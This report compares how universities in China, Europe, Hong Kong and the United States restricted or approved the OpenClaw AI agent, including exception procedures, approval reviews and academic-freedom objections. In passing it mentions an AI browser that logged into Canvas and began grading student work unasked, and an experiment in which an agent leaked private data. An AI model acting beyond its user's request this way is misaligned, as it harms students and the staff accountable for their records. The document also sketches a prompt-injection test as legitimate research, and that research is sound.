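More than a dozen universities issued notices between 9 and 12 March, according to AcademicJobs' *Multiple Chinese Universities Issue Urgent Bans on OpenClaw AI Agent*. AcademicJobs is a recruitment site, and its article dates OpenClaw's launch to January 2026, two months after the actual launch, so some of the details below may be wrong.

| University | Date | Rule, according to AcademicJobs |
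|---|---|---|
| Zhuhai College of Science and Technology | 10 March | Total ban on campus; users must uninstall immediately and wipe the data; the college scans for violations |
| Anhui Normal University | 10 March | No deployment unless essential; no use on campus network devices that handle sensitive data |
| Wuhan University of Science and Technology | 11 March | No private installation on campus devices; prior approval for any use; no upload of sensitive data |
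| Jiangsu Normal University | 11 March | Only on isolated virtual machines or cloud servers; no exposure to the public internet |
| Central China Normal University | 9 March | No installation on office servers; checks on internet exposure and permissions |

Only the Zhuhai college's rule is a blanket ban, and it is the only one with a reported method of finding violations. That method may find few of them. If the college scans its network from outside each machine, it will find only copies of OpenClaw that accept connections from other computers. The scan would probably miss copies with the default settings but catch misconfigured ones. It is worth running because the misconfigured copies are more dangerous, but it can't enforce a total ban.

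Anhui Normal's rule depends on what counts as "essential", and AcademicJobs doesn't report who decides that. If the person who wants the agent decides, the rule is closer to strong advice. Jiangsu Normal avoids that question by allowing OpenClaw for any purpose, provided it is isolated. Its rule is easier to apply, but isolation makes the agent less useful, as it did on Dubrink's separate machine.

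Wuhan's notice is the most detailed. Researchers can apply to use OpenClaw. Approved researchers must run it in a sandbox with minimal permissions, install only skills on an approved list, keep full logs and report emergencies. Nobody may upload data such as theses or student files. For researchers, this is much better than Zhuhai's ban, provided the university responds to applications.

NTD's *China’s OpenClaw AI Boom Turns Into a Security Crackdown* (2026) reports that Nanjing Institute of Technology also ordered staff and students to uninstall OpenClaw from campus systems. NTD strongly opposes the Chinese government, but it cites the university notices, and the order resembles Zhuhai's.

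Notices that universities posted on their own sites are milder. Shanghai Jian Qiao University advises against installing OpenClaw on a main work device and recommends isolating it, but does not ban it. Its notice repeats the risks in CNCERT's alert and adds some practical ones. For instance, the agent's heartbeat uses paid model time while the user is away, which can lead to an enormous bill.

The University of Chinese Academy of Sciences' *关于OpenClaw等开源AI智能体网络安全风险排查* is a checklist for people who already run OpenClaw. It gives Linux, Mac and Windows commands for checking whether the program's gateway is open to the campus network. Users should then restrict the gateway to their own machine, set a random access token of at least 32 characters, move the agent to an account with few privileges and replace its keys. They must also keep campus passwords, bank details and confidential research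 data away from the agent. The university links to Microsoft's guidance.

The IT department at Xiamen University Tan Kah Kee College has a long analysis on its site reporting at least 110 disclosed flaws in OpenClaw by the end of February, three of them with published attack code. On 26 March, Lin Ziyu, an associate professor at Xiamen University itself, gave a public lecture on using the program. It was billed as a first lesson in raising a lobster, and the series also has a practical session on OpenClaw for university teachers. Lin's slides open with a warning from the bank Morgan Stanley that OpenClaw is still experimental, hard to use, unreliable and risky. Chinese universities therefore had no single policy on OpenClaw in March, and only a few banned it.

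### Paying to have it removed

Within days of the warnings, people were advertising removal services on Xianyu, Alibaba's second-hand marketplace. Cao and Jiang, in *China's OpenClaw users paid to install viral AI agent*, found "uninstall OpenClaw" trending there. One seller in Shanghai charged 299 yuan, about $44. The Online Citizen reports prices of up to $87, and more for home visits. It also cites a user who put the price of installation at 599 yuan and removal at 299.

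The story spread widely, but the Shanghai seller had completed only a little over ten jobs. A trending search term may reflect curiosity as much as demand. Nobody has shown that the customers worked for restricted institutions, and some had probably just lost interest.

According to AcademicJobs, Shen Yang, a professor at Tsinghua University, warned that OpenClaw's own uninstaller leaves remnants and advised users to make a backup, clean up by hand and revoke the permissions they had granted. Revoking permissions matters most, and a stranger hired on Xianyu can't easily do it without getting into the customer's accounts. Shanghai Jian Qiao University warned that people who pay somebody to install OpenClaw may be giving a thief access. Paying somebody to remove it carries the same risk.

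### Domestic versions

By mid-March, Chinese users had many alternatives to OpenClaw. MEXC's *Chinese gov't and state-owned firms are warning employees to avoid installing OpenClaw* (2026), a reposted news article, lists Tencent's WorkBuddy, ByteDance's ArkClaw, Alibaba's CoPaw and Zhipu's AutoClaw. MiniMax had launched MaxClaw in late February. Caixin Global's *Tech Brief (March 12)* (2026) reports that Huawei was testing an assistant called Xiaoyi Claw and that Tencent released its range of agents on 10 March, the day of CNCERT's alert. The National Supercomputing Internet, a computing platform, offered every user 10 million free tokens (the units in which AI companies meter model use) for OpenClaw on the day the NVDB published its advice.

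Regulators can hold a domestic supplier responsible, but its software isn't necessarily more secure. Qihoo 360, one of China's best-known security firms, released an assistant based on OpenClaw and left a private encryption key in the installation package, according to OECD's *Chinese AI Security Firm Leaks SSL Private Key in OpenClaw-Based Product* (2026), another of its AI-generated entries. OpenClaw has had many flaws, but 360 introduced this one. Websites use such keys to prove that they are genuine. This was a "wildcard" key, valid for many related web addresses, so anyone who extracted it could have impersonated the company's servers and intercepted users' traffic.

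### From warnings to national rules

*Guidelines released to curb OpenClaw security risks* (Cui, 2026) reports that on 22 March CNCERT and the Cyberspace Security Association of China published fuller guidelines, with separate advice for individuals, companies, cloud providers and developers. The guidelines advise individuals to use a dedicated device, a virtual machine or a container (a lighter kind of isolation), and not to install OpenClaw on their everyday office computer, according to ChainCatcher's *The National Internet Emergency Center and others released the OpenClaw Security Usage*. This brought the public advice closer to the internal notices reportedly issued two weeks earlier.

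By then, the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), the industry ministry's research institute, had begun work on a standard for "Claw" products. Cao and Jiang report that the standard would require permissions that users can manage and a visible record of how the agent carries out a task.

On 8 May, China's internet regulator, economic planning commission and industry ministry jointly issued national guidelines on AI agents, according to Xinhua's *China unveils guidelines to regulate, boost innovative development of AI agents* (2026). The guidelines define agents broadly, as systems that can perceive, remember, decide, interact and act autonomously, in Sinocism's translation. Huanqiu's commentary *经济热点快评|为何要给“会干活的AI”立规矩?* calls them China's first rules specifically for agents and gives OpenClaw as an example of the risks that made them necessary.

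The guidelines' main purpose, however, is to promote the use of agents. Caixin Global (2026) links them to a target of 70% adoption of smart terminals and AI agents by 2027. The 19 priority uses include government services, education and banking, according to the University of Hong Kong's *智能体规范应用与创新发展实施意见* (2026). These sectors were restricting OpenClaw in March. No report suggests that the guidelines cancelled the March notices, but a state bank that wants agents now has the support of national policy, though it still has to choose which ones to use.

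In June, CAICT published *企业级智能体技术与应用研究报告* (2026), a report it wrote with 360, the company that had shipped the private key three months earlier. The report promotes agents that an organisation runs on its own systems and describes uses in finance, government, education and medicine.

Also in June, China issued a national standard that gives agents a kind of digital identity card, according to Cao's *AI agents get ‘digital ID cards’ under China’s first connectivity standard* (2026). Companies that adopt it might find it easier to tell an agent's actions from its owner's. In July, the China Internet Association released a voluntary pact on personal data and agents, according to TechNode's *Chinese internet firms sign AI agent data protection pact* (2026). On 4 November, CAICT and 19 other organisations, including Huawei, Alibaba and Tencent, launched a broader pact. ChinaTechNews' *Chinese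 Tech Giants and State Academy Issue National Self-Discipline Pact* (2026) lists its eight commitments, which include stronger security and faster deployment of agents in industry.

A separate set of rules from July covers humanlike companions, not programs that operate a computer (Stanciuc, 2026, *China's AI companion rules force Doubao, Qwen shutdowns*). These rules are easy to confuse with the March restrictions because ByteDance and Alibaba withdrew user-created "agents" from their chatbots just before the July rules took effect.

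### Did use move to less governed tools?

Opponents of bans often argue that bans drive staff to tools nobody supervises. The Chinese restrictions cover so many people that they should be a good test of this, but nobody has published how many employees used OpenClaw before the notices, how many stopped, or what they used afterwards. The institutions that made staff declare their copies presumably know how many used it before the notices.

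The dates do little to support the argument for displacement. MaxClaw came out before the notices, and Tencent's products came out the day before Bloomberg reported the notices. These companies were responding to a craze and would have released their versions whatever the banks did. The brokerages that Liao and Chen describe aren't evidence of displacement either, since they are different firms from the banks and nobody reports that they took over the banks' users.

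ETO's *OpenClaw takes China by storm* (2026), a digest of Chinese technology news, offers the closest thing to evidence that people kept using OpenClaw in secret. It links to a report from 30 March about a black market in which OpenClaw users obtained tokens by fraud. This use was ungoverned, but the users wanted to avoid paying for expensive foreign models, not to get around an employer's ban. ETO also lists installation events in three cities, reported on 14 March, which show that demand survived the warnings, at least among the public.

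The best argument for displacement comes from the wording of the restrictions. Bloomberg's sources described rules against installing OpenClaw on office devices, but ArkClaw runs in ByteDance's cloud and needs no installation. An employee could open it in a browser, give it work documents and perhaps believe that this was allowed. The employer would have less oversight, because its IT department would have lost sight of the data, although Beijing has far more power over ByteDance than over an open-source project started by an Austrian. This could easily have happened in March, though no one has documented a case.

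## Colorado State University and the University of Helsinki: bans with exceptions for research

Restricting OpenClaw is more complicated for universities than for most companies, because some university staff study AI agents. In the first half of 2026, Colorado State University in the United States and the University of Helsinki in Finland both told people to keep the program off university machines. Both let researchers apply for permission to use it, but on quite different terms.

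### Colorado State's advisory

Colorado State University's *Cybersecurity* page has a short alert, covering university devices and accounts, in which students, faculty and staff are "advised to not use" OpenClaw. Claw Times, a website that covers AI agents, describes the alert as a ban on every device the university owns or manages, but it isn't clear that the university banned the program.

The advisory's content is closer to a ban. As Claw Times quotes it, people must not use OpenClaw to "access, process, or store university-related information", wherever the program is running. There is also a procedure for exceptions, which would be unnecessary if the advisory were only advice. But neither account mentions a penalty or a technical block. The advisory is probably best read as a politely worded instruction. "Ban" is fair shorthand for that, as long as readers don't take it to mean that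 IT staff are removing the program from people's laptops.

Neither account has a date. On the cybersecurity page, the OpenClaw alert is below one about an attack on Canvas, the system students use for course materials and assignments. The university first reported that attack on 6 May, according to *Breaking news CSU impacted by Canvas cybersecurity attack* (2026) from the local radio station KCSU. If the page lists its newest alerts first, the OpenClaw alert is older than that. It can't be older than 30 January, when the program was renamed OpenClaw. Claw Times describes February's *Agents of Chaos* experiment as recent, so March or April seems most likely.

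The Division of IT says it issued the advisory because of the agent's abilities, and notes that the agent can act "even when a user is not actively at the computer".

Anyone who has installed OpenClaw on a managed device or connected it to a university account must immediately revoke its access to services such as Microsoft 365, Canvas and OneDrive. An instructor's Canvas login gives access to a whole class's records, and the US law FERPA protects the privacy of student education records. The university also recommends uninstalling OpenClaw and checking sent mail, cloud storage activity and the calendar for anything unexpected.

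Revoking access is the first step at Colorado State, as it was at CloudOne Digital. Colorado State then leaves the search to the user, whereas CloudOne Digital's IT team examined the device. Users are well placed to spot an email they didn't write, but the sent folder won't show whether an agent leaked a file through the command line or by passing it to the company that runs the language model. Claw Times doesn't mention a duty to report the installation, so the university may never learn how many installations there were.

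Colorado State University already had rules for using AI with sensitive data. Its *Generative AI Tools at CSU* approves only three tools for data such as grades, unpublished research and personnel files: CSU-GPT (the university's own chatbot), Microsoft Copilot Chat and Microsoft Teams Premium. People may use other tools, including ChatGPT and Claude, with public information.

OpenClaw was therefore already prohibited for student records. The advisory also restricts harmless work, such as drafting a public announcement on an office laptop. This added restriction seems reasonable because the rule about public information depends on a person choosing what to paste into a chatbot, and the user of an agent can't guarantee that it will open only public files.

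Researchers who consider OpenClaw essential to their work can request an exception through the IT Help Desk portal. They must document the purpose of the research, the sensitivity of the data, the safeguards they propose and how long they will use the program.

These are ordinary questions in university IT. UC Santa Cruz's *Security Exceptions* similarly requires any campus unit seeking an exception to explain why it needs one, which rule it can't follow, how it will reduce the risk and how long the exception will last. For example, a unit might move a computer with an outdated operating system behind a firewall and monitor it more closely. Colorado State's main addition is the question about data. Claw Times doesn't report who decides on the requests or by what criteria, so it's hard for a researcher to predict the decision before applying.

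### Helsinki's ban on a kind of software

From 7 May, the University of Helsinki (2026) prohibited OpenClaw "and similar personal autonomous agent platforms" on centrally managed university devices. In a notice dated 28 May, it cited ethical, data protection and security reasons, and concluded that the risk was greater than it was prepared to accept.

The notice lists IronClaw, ZeroClaw and Nanobot as examples of similar platforms. The university explains that OpenClaw, being an open-source project, "may change its name and appear as new versions". That was a reasonable worry, since the program had gone through five names in under ten weeks. The explanation doesn't quite fit the examples, because Nanobot is an alternative to OpenClaw and not a new name for it, but the rule covers both renamed versions and alternatives. It is also easier to apply than CloudOne Digital's wording, "any related/associated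 tools". A developer might still be unsure whether it covers a coding agent such as Claude Code, which is autonomous but perhaps not "personal" in the sense Helsinki means.

The University of Helsinki had found copies of OpenClaw on its managed devices, with no reported damage, and noticed growing interest in the program. Its ban was still a precaution, though the university had somewhat more evidence than Massive did in January. It doesn't publish how many installations it found or how it found them.

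Because the ban covers only managed devices, the IT department can check whether people comply. But the ban doesn't cover a personal laptop with access to a university mailbox, even though Helsinki names personal data and non-public information among its main concerns. Other university rules may well cover that case.

The University of Oulu, also in Finland, is restricting personal devices directly. *Restrictions on the work use of devices that are not centrally managed* announces limits on using the university's digital services from such devices, starting with staff in ICT and in premises and security. Oulu's reasons are that leaked data has become easier to misuse and that attackers exploit new vulnerabilities faster. This kind of restriction should work against any agent that runs on the user's own machine. It is also a much bigger imposition than banning an agent by name, because it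 affects people who don't use OpenClaw.

Helsinki's exception is for AI research. Applicants write to Sasu Tarkoma, dean of the Faculty of Science, who may grant permission at his discretion but only under these conditions:

- The agent runs in an isolated environment.
- Its accounts exist only for this purpose and have limited rights.
- All the information it processes is either open to the public or synthetic, meaning invented for the test.

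Because the conditions are public, researchers can tell before applying whether a project might qualify. The conditions also exclude many projects. A historian who wants an agent to sort scanned letters, for example, has no way to apply under the notice, because the project uses AI but doesn't study it. Wuhan University of Science and Technology's March notice was broader, according to AcademicJobs, and let researchers in any subject apply.

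### Hong Kong's rule for the campus network

The Chinese University of Hong Kong (CUHK, 2026) published its rule on 27 March, after the territory's privacy commissioner had issued a statement about agents. The university tells users not to install OpenClaw or its variants on machines connected to the campus network. They must not use any AI agent to process personal data, and they should avoid giving agents excessive permissions. The notice has no exception for research.

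A rule for devices on a university's network covers different machines than a rule for devices the university owns or manages. The table shows how each rule, as published, applies to four ordinary situations.

| Where OpenClaw runs | Colorado State | Helsinki | CUHK |
|---|---|---|---|
| University laptop, used at home | Prohibited | Prohibited if centrally managed | Prohibited once the laptop joins the campus network |
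| University-owned lab computer that the IT department doesn't manage | Prohibited | Outside the ban | Prohibited if on the campus network |
| Personal laptop on campus Wi-Fi, with no university account or data | Outside the advisory | Outside the ban | Prohibited |
| Personal laptop at home, connected to a university mailbox | Prohibited | Outside the ban | Prohibited if the agent processes personal data, as it almost certainly would |

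The last row is probably the most important, because many people want an agent for their mailbox. Colorado State's rules on accounts and information cover this use, as does CUHK's rule on personal data, and all of these rules depend on people's honesty.

The case in the third row is less serious because a hijacked agent on a student's laptop has no university login to steal. It could still attack other machines, which is a reason to keep it off the network. CUHK's rule is the strictest of the three here.

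### One experiment under both procedures

Suppose a researcher wants to know how often an OpenClaw agent obeys instructions a stranger has hidden in an email. She plans to test it first on 500 invented messages, 50 of them containing hidden instructions, and then on real student email, which is messier and would make the result more convincing.

The first stage fits Helsinki's exception because the project is AI research and the messages are synthetic. She sets up a virtual machine and a new mailbox with no link to her own, then applies to the dean. She would have to ask whether "isolated" means cut off from the internet entirely or only from the university's own systems. The first would require a model that runs locally, while the second would make the test easy to arrange.

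At Colorado State, she describes the same plan in her exception request. The purpose is to test prompt injection, the data is not sensitive, the safeguards are the virtual machine and the throwaway account, and the duration might be eight weeks. The university would seem to have no good reason to refuse. Invented email is hardly "university-related information", so she might not need the exception if she rents a server outside the university and uses no university account, though a cautious researcher would ask anyway.

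Such a test is still useful with invented data. In *Agents of Chaos*, an agent gave away private details that were also invented, and the leak was as informative as a real one would have been.

The second stage wouldn't meet Helsinki's data condition, which applies even to projects that the dean approves, because student email is neither open nor synthetic. Getting the students' consent wouldn't change that, and neither would removing their names, since anonymised email is still real and not public. The researcher could instead use a public collection, such as the emails of the collapsed energy company Enron, which a US regulator released in 2003. Those emails are real and messy, but they come from office workers of a generation ago.

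Colorado State's form doesn't rule out the second stage. Applicants report how sensitive their data is, but the form sets no limit. But the university's other rules make approval unlikely, because student information is sensitive data and OpenClaw isn't one of the three tools approved for it.

The Colorado State University System's *Interim Guidelines for the Use of AI in University Operations* requires staff to consult the chief information security officer before they enter "restricted" or "private" data into an AI tool. It also treats any data that an AI tool collects about students as part of their educational record, which FERPA protects. This rule is demanding for an agent with a memory, because the notes OpenClaw saves about a student's messages would become protected records too, and somebody would have to find, secure and eventually delete them. The guidelines cover administration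 and don't address research, so they don't strictly bind her, but whoever reviews the request would probably start from them.

Her best chance would be to ask for less. She could give the agent a copy of some consenting students' old messages, on a machine that can't send email, and use a local model so that nothing goes to an outside company. But those students' correspondents haven't consented, and she would normally also need approval from an ethics board. A reviewer could reasonably tell her to publish the synthetic results first.

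Helsinki's procedure refuses an applicant quickly and predictably, while Colorado State's takes longer and will probably also end in refusal. A fixed rule is fairer to applicants and cheaper to run, but it can't allow for an unusually careful project. Helsinki's choice seems better for now because the software is so new and so prone to leaking data. However, it prevents anyone there from measuring how agents treat real private email, which is what the university is worried about.

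### How SUNY's DeepSeek ban differs

American public universities had banned AI software before, for other reasons. The State University of New York (SUNY) prohibits the Chinese model DeepSeek, in line with an order from Governor Kathy Hochul that covers government devices and networks. The University at Buffalo, which is part of SUNY, bars everyone from downloading, accessing or using DeepSeek on university-owned devices or while connected to its network, according to *DeepSeek AI SUNY & state ban* (Zamer, 2026). Researchers can email questions, but Zamer doesn't describe an exception.

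Hochul's stated concern was DeepSeek's "connection to foreign government surveillance and censorship", including its potential use to collect users' data and steal technology secrets. This objection is about who might receive the data, and it applies even though DeepSeek's chatbot can't delete a file or send an email from the user's account. Helsinki and Colorado State object to what OpenClaw can do on a computer, regardless of its developer's nationality.

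The reason for a ban affects which safeguards could justify an exception. Limited accounts and an isolated machine reduce the harm an agent can do, so they address Helsinki's concern about OpenClaw fairly well. They do little to stop a chatbot company from passing on whatever people type. Synthetic data would help in both cases because it contains nothing sensitive.

Southern Methodist University (SMU), in Texas, grades its data as public, private or restricted, and a table in its *Using AI Tools with University Data* lists which tools people may use with each grade. DeepSeek and "OpenClaw/MoltBot" are unavailable for all three grades, while Claude and Gemini are available for public data and Microsoft's Copilot Chat is available for all three. The table is easy to follow, but it doesn't show researchers what would make DeepSeek or OpenClaw acceptable.

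Buffalo requires a software review for every AI tool, so it doesn't need a separate ban on OpenClaw. Similarly, the University of Missouri System's *Responsible Use of AI Tools* restricts AI that can take actions until the institution approves it, without singling out a product.

### The objection from academic freedom

The fullest argument against requiring researchers to ask permission to use software comes from the University of Colorado Boulder, a separate institution from Colorado State. Brown, Brown and colleagues (2025) wrote *Report on Secure Computing Standards and Academic Freedom* on behalf of a working group of the Boulder Faculty Assembly. They finished it on 3 November 2025, three weeks before the first version of OpenClaw existed. The report is about the university's general security standard for computers, not AI agents.

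The standard dates from 2022 and applies to all university computers. Among other things, they must run software that is still supported, enroll in central management, encrypt their disks, run Microsoft's Defender security software and back up university data to approved cloud storage. An exemption requires a "compelling business reason" and approval from both the provost and the chief operating officer.

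Brown and colleagues agree that current software and disk encryption are good practice, but they object to the exemption process because research departs from good practice all the time. A microscope may work only with a program whose maker no longer exists. Reproducing a published result may require the old software that produced it. Under the standard, each departure requires its own application, and the IT office had promised criteria for judging applications but still hadn't supplied any. The working group calls this "a permission slip to conduct scholarship" and argues that it is incompatible with the academic freedom that the university's governing rules protect.

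The group also worries about who might see a researcher's work. In 1998, while defending an antitrust case, Microsoft tried to obtain the research material of two professors who were writing a book about its competition with Netscape. A federal appeals court upheld the decision to block the request. Brown and colleagues point out that at Boulder, the professors' files would be on Microsoft's servers by default.

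The EDR software that Boulder requires on each computer records the programs a person runs, details of their files, and the full address of every web page they visit, which often includes their search terms. It sends these records to the security company. The management software lets administrators read and delete files remotely.

Brown and colleagues give the example of a researcher who mentions an article to coworkers in a hallway. When the coworkers look it up, an administrator can infer from the records who was in the conversation, when it happened and what it was about. Brown and colleagues don't accuse anyone at Boulder of doing this. They argue that people who know such records exist will avoid reading about sensitive subjects, and that a promise not to look at the records won't reassure them. The same concern had spread through the University of California, where the academic senate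 called for a delay to mandatory EDR in June 2025 and more than 1,500 faculty members signed an open letter.

In April 2025, before the working group reported, Boulder's provost, Russ Moore, and its vice chancellor for information technology, Marin Stanek, made the administration's case to staff in *IT steps we all must take to protect campus resources*. They said that universities were increasingly the targets of aggressive attacks, and cited a recent one on New York University that exposed admissions data for millions of applicants, going back to the 1980s. They argued that EDR detects advanced threats that ordinary antivirus software misses. They acknowledged that "a small number of researchers" had needs that didn't fit the standard, and said the IT office was working with them individually.

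The two sides disagree most sharply about how common those needs are. If Moore and Stanek are right that only a few researchers are affected, handling their requests one at a time is reasonable. If such needs are as routine as the working group believes, the same approach will overwhelm the IT office and delay a lot of research. Counting the requests would help settle this. The privacy complaint doesn't depend on that count, because it applies to everyone with a monitored computer, including people who never ask for an exemption.

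The argument about monitoring resumed in March 2026 over ChatGPT Edu, a version of ChatGPT that the university had bought. CPR News' *CU faculty, staff and students push back against university-controlled AI rollout* (2026) reports that Ann Stevens, by then Boulder's provost, said conversations with the tool are private and the IT department can't monitor them. Faculty members replied that somebody could still obtain the logs through a public records request.

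The working group's case against exemptions is weaker when applied to OpenClaw. Boulder's standard affects every old microscope, whereas Helsinki's ban affects one kind of program, and an academic dean decides on exceptions under published conditions. The criticism applies more to Colorado State, as long as researchers there don't know who judges their requests or how. A student's email also belongs to the student as much as to the scientist who wants to study it, and ethics boards have for decades required permission for research that involves other people's private information.

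The objection is stronger for the experiment with invented email, which requires an application even though it threatens nobody's privacy. The University of Oulu's guidance on locally run AI distinguishes standard workstations from research devices, because the two can differ greatly in access rights, isolation and risk. Using that distinction, a university could approve a set of isolated research machines once and let people test agents on them with synthetic data without applying each time.

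Monitoring is harder to resolve because a university that wants to find OpenClaw on its laptops will probably use the sort of software that Brown and colleagues oppose, which also records what everyone else reads. Staff at Helsinki might reasonably ask what else the university can detect with whatever tools it used to find its installations.

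## Universities that require approval: Missouri, Maryland, Kansas and the Wharton School

Helsinki and Colorado State prohibit OpenClaw but consider exceptions for research. Several other American universities have an approval rule, which forbids agents until the university has reviewed the tool, the data or the purpose. Both kinds of rule require staff to ask before they run an agent, but an approval rule lets everyone ask, including the historian with scanned letters whom Helsinki's exception leaves out. A tool that passes the review may also become available to the whole university.

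### Three answers from Missouri

The University of Missouri System's help page on AI tools, dated 6 May 2026, comes from one of its four campuses, the Missouri University of Science and Technology (Missouri S&T) in Rolla. Missouri S&T's *Accessing Knowledge Base Articles* shows the campus's name at the top of the help portal. The summary of the AI tools page mentions OpenClaw, but the page's rules cover any AI tool that can take actions, such as sending email or updating records.

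The page gives staff three different answers about whether they may use an agent. It first tells them not to enable agent features "unless they are explicitly approved by the institution". A few lines later, it describes agent features that lack approval as "high risk" and says staff should use them "with extreme caution", which implies that they are allowed. Further down, it includes "Using Agentic AI" in a list of "Prohibited or High-Risk Use", without mentioning approval.

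The list's other items don't settle the matter, because they include both entering protected student information into unapproved tools, which is clearly forbidden, and relying on AI output without checking it, which is bad practice but hardly a violation.

Suppose a department secretary has a university account for ChatGPT, one of two tools the page approves, and notices that it offers an agent mode. Under the first passage, she needs separate approval for agent mode, because the rule applies to features and the approval of ChatGPT doesn't cover all of them. The second passage would let her try it carefully on something harmless, and the third might prohibit it permanently.

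The university probably meant the first reading. If it had banned all agent use, it would have no reason to mention approval, and if caution were enough, nobody would need to apply. The secretary should therefore leave the mode off until she has written permission.

The wording matters because the help page cites the university's acceptable use policy. Violators can lose access to university computing and face discipline, according to the University of Missouri System's *110.005 acceptable use policy*. Missouri S&T's *University of Missouri System Acceptable Use Policy* has the campus handle misuse case by case and lets its information security officer restrict a person's access in the meantime. An employee who had relied on the phrase "extreme caution" would have a decent defence, but with a clearer page they wouldn't need one.

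In its guidance for teachers, the University of Missouri System's *AI Agents* uses a third standard. Teachers should not use agents with a university account "without consulting with the Division of IT", a weaker requirement than getting its approval. They also should not open Canvas with an unapproved AI browser. The guidance mentions a reported case in which Perplexity's Comet browser logged in to Canvas and began grading student work without being asked.

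A purchasing policy set by the university's governing board requires the IT compliance team at Missouri S&T to review each use of a piece of software. The review also sets the most sensitive level of data the software may handle. Missouri S&T's *Why Does IT Need to Review My Software?* explains that student names and university email addresses are level 3 data, so nobody may enter them into software approved only for level 1 or 2. A secretary with approval for an agent that books rooms would need to apply again before using it to write to students.

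The university has also made it easier to install approved programs. Missouri S&T's *Use new self-install software on S&T Windows computers* (2026) reports that IT staff put ThreatLocker on managed Windows computers in May. When an approved program needs administrator rights, the user clicks a button to request them. IT plans to respond the same business day, which gives people less reason to bypass the review. But this process covers only installation, and the secretary's agent mode runs inside a website she may already use.

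### What the reviewers check

The University of Maryland, Baltimore, requires everyone to get approval before using an AI tool on university devices or networks or with university data. According to the university's *Ensuring Safe and Responsible Use of AI on Campus*, reviewers look at the risk score that Microsoft Cloud App Security, a product for monitoring online services, gives each application. Higher scores mean lower risk, and any application that scores below 7 out of 10 is considered high risk and gets a further review.

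The threshold applies to all AI applications, but the score alone doesn't decide approval. An application that scores 8 still needs approval, and one that scores 6 may still get it. Tools that process personal, research or sensitive data receive closer scrutiny whatever their score. Approved tools go into a public registry, so the next person doesn't have to apply for the same one.

A score is a quick way to sort a long queue of chatbots and note-taking apps, but it is less useful for agents, because the same service would get the same score whether it summarised a public web page or controlled somebody's mailbox. A score is even less useful for OpenClaw, because people run it themselves with a model of their choice. A rating of the model's provider wouldn't cover the skills a user has installed or the files the agent can open.

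The University of Minnesota's security team assesses a vendor before the vendor gets access to university data, and again whenever the use changes significantly or the product changes, "particularly for new model versions or updates". The university's *Artificial Intelligence* explains that an update can let an agent call new outside services or make its language model behave differently, so an approval from March may no longer describe the product by June.

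The rule would require many reviews, because OpenClaw's developers release updates every few days and even the large AI companies replace their models several times a year. If the team followed it literally, it would either do little else or start approving updates without proper review. Minnesota also prefers vendors that document their security programme, and a volunteer project may have nobody to fill in the questionnaire. This probably favours agents from big companies, which a university security team may prefer anyway.

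Most AI tools ask new users to click "I agree", and the University of Wisconsin-Eau Claire's *Artificial Intelligence (AI) Guidance* warns staff that this creates a contract, which the other universities mostly don't mention. Employees who accept the terms without authority to sign for the university "may face personal consequences", including responsibility for complying with them. Maryland's Baltimore campus similarly doesn't count a click-through agreement as authorised use, even for a free app.

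Eau Claire's guidance covers AI in general, but three of its rules would apply to OpenClaw. Its IT department must approve any AI tool that somebody buys, installs on university property or uses with university data. For tools used with university data, it checks how the tool stores and transmits data, whether it has a secure login, encryption and access controls, and whether it complies with the law. A chatbot in a browser can avoid all three rules if the user gives it no university data, but OpenClaw always needs approval on a university computer because somebody has to install it.

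### Approved tools and forbidden systems

The University of Kansas recommends one agent product, Microsoft Copilot Studio, to anyone signed in with a university account, and doesn't require each person to apply first. Custom agents should go through an IT review before people use them. The university's *AI Agents*, last updated in June 2026, covers AI browsers, the agent modes of ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude, and programs that control a computer, such as Claude Code.

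Kansas also bars staff from letting an agent control an active session in a critical system, including those for clinical care, personnel, finance and research. A finance officer who has logged in to the accounts system therefore can't ask an agent to click through it, even if the university has approved the agent. The officer could copy some figures into a separate file for the agent without breaking this rule, but doing so might still break the rules on confidential data.

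Units that want to automate official work such as admissions, advising or grading need a documented review before they start. Kansas is less strict about research and considers agents potentially suitable in "controlled research environments" with appropriate safeguards. Studies with human subjects or identifiable data also need an ethics board's approval.

Kansas's limit on sessions is one of the better rules in this group. It names systems that employees recognise, and it covers the situation where an agent could do the most damage, when a user is already logged in and the agent has that person's full permissions. Its weakness is that the university relies on people to follow it, as Colorado State does with its rule on accounts.

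UCLA Health, the University of California's hospital system in Los Angeles, has gone further. Its *Note on Agentic AI Tools* describes OpenClaw and similar products from Anthropic and OpenAI as "not authorized for use", because the access they need is "inherently dangerous". Staff may use only applications on an approved list. A tool could in principle be added to the list, but UCLA Health objects to system-level access itself. Better settings or a more reputable vendor wouldn't remove that objection, so for now the rule works as a ban. That's understandable at a hospital, where a work account may give access to patients' records.

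The University of Vermont leaves more to the user. University of Vermont's *Agentic AI Guidance*, an early version updated on 31 August 2026, treats whatever an agent does as the act of the person who authorised it. Before using one for university work, people should answer seven questions:

1. Has the university approved the tool for this kind of work?
2. What data will the agent be able to reach?
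3. Does it need that much access?
4. Could the task involve sensitive or regulated information?
5. What could go wrong if it misunderstands the task?
6. Will a person review important actions before they happen?
7. Can somebody check afterwards what it did?

The answer to the first question can settle the matter, and people are most likely to get the second question wrong. Vermont tells them to assume that the agent can reach everything their own account can, unless a technical limit prevents it. For a default installation of OpenClaw on an office laptop, a correct answer would include every saved password and old spreadsheet. So far, Vermont has published technical settings for only one agent, Claude Code.

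The University of Alabama in Huntsville evaluated OpenClaw and approved it for public data only, the same approval it gives Claude, according to its *List of Approved AI Tools*. Southern Methodist University doesn't allow OpenClaw even for public data. Huntsville's approval makes most sense for a machine that holds only public data.

Florida State University's IT department helps people get agents and set them up safely. The university's *AgenticAI* offers faculty, staff and research teams accounts that include Claude Code and Claude Cowork, an Anthropic agent for office tasks. As at Naver, people who get an agent this way have less reason to install another one in secret.

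### Wharton's guidelines, and whether they bind anyone

The Wharton School, the business school of the University of Pennsylvania (Penn), has written the most detailed document of this kind, the *Agentic AI Guidelines*. The guidelines assume that university policy does not prohibit agents and that somebody therefore has to restrict them. They cover agents that access university systems, but not an agent that only tidies a folder on one computer or one that a Penn employee uses on a third-party website.

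Their central proposal concerns the PennKey, Penn's login for most university services. After logging in once, a user can open several systems from the same browser without logging in again, because the browser holds a session that those systems accept. An agent that controls the browser inherits the session, so it looks like the user to each system.

Wharton proposes to let agents reach Penn's systems only through "mechanisms explicitly intended and documented to support that access". A professor who asked OpenClaw to download this week's essays through a signed-in browser would break the rule, even though he may download them himself. He could make the same request through a documented connection for agents, if Canvas had one. Anyone caught breaking the rule would at least lose access to the system until the university had worked out how to fix the problem.

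The ban on agents using staff logins is only a proposal, which the guidelines introduce with "A direct policy would read like". As an alternative, they suggest a short policy that refers to separate guidelines, which the university could update without changing the policy. Wharton would prefer a Penn-wide rule because people in every school have a PennKey.

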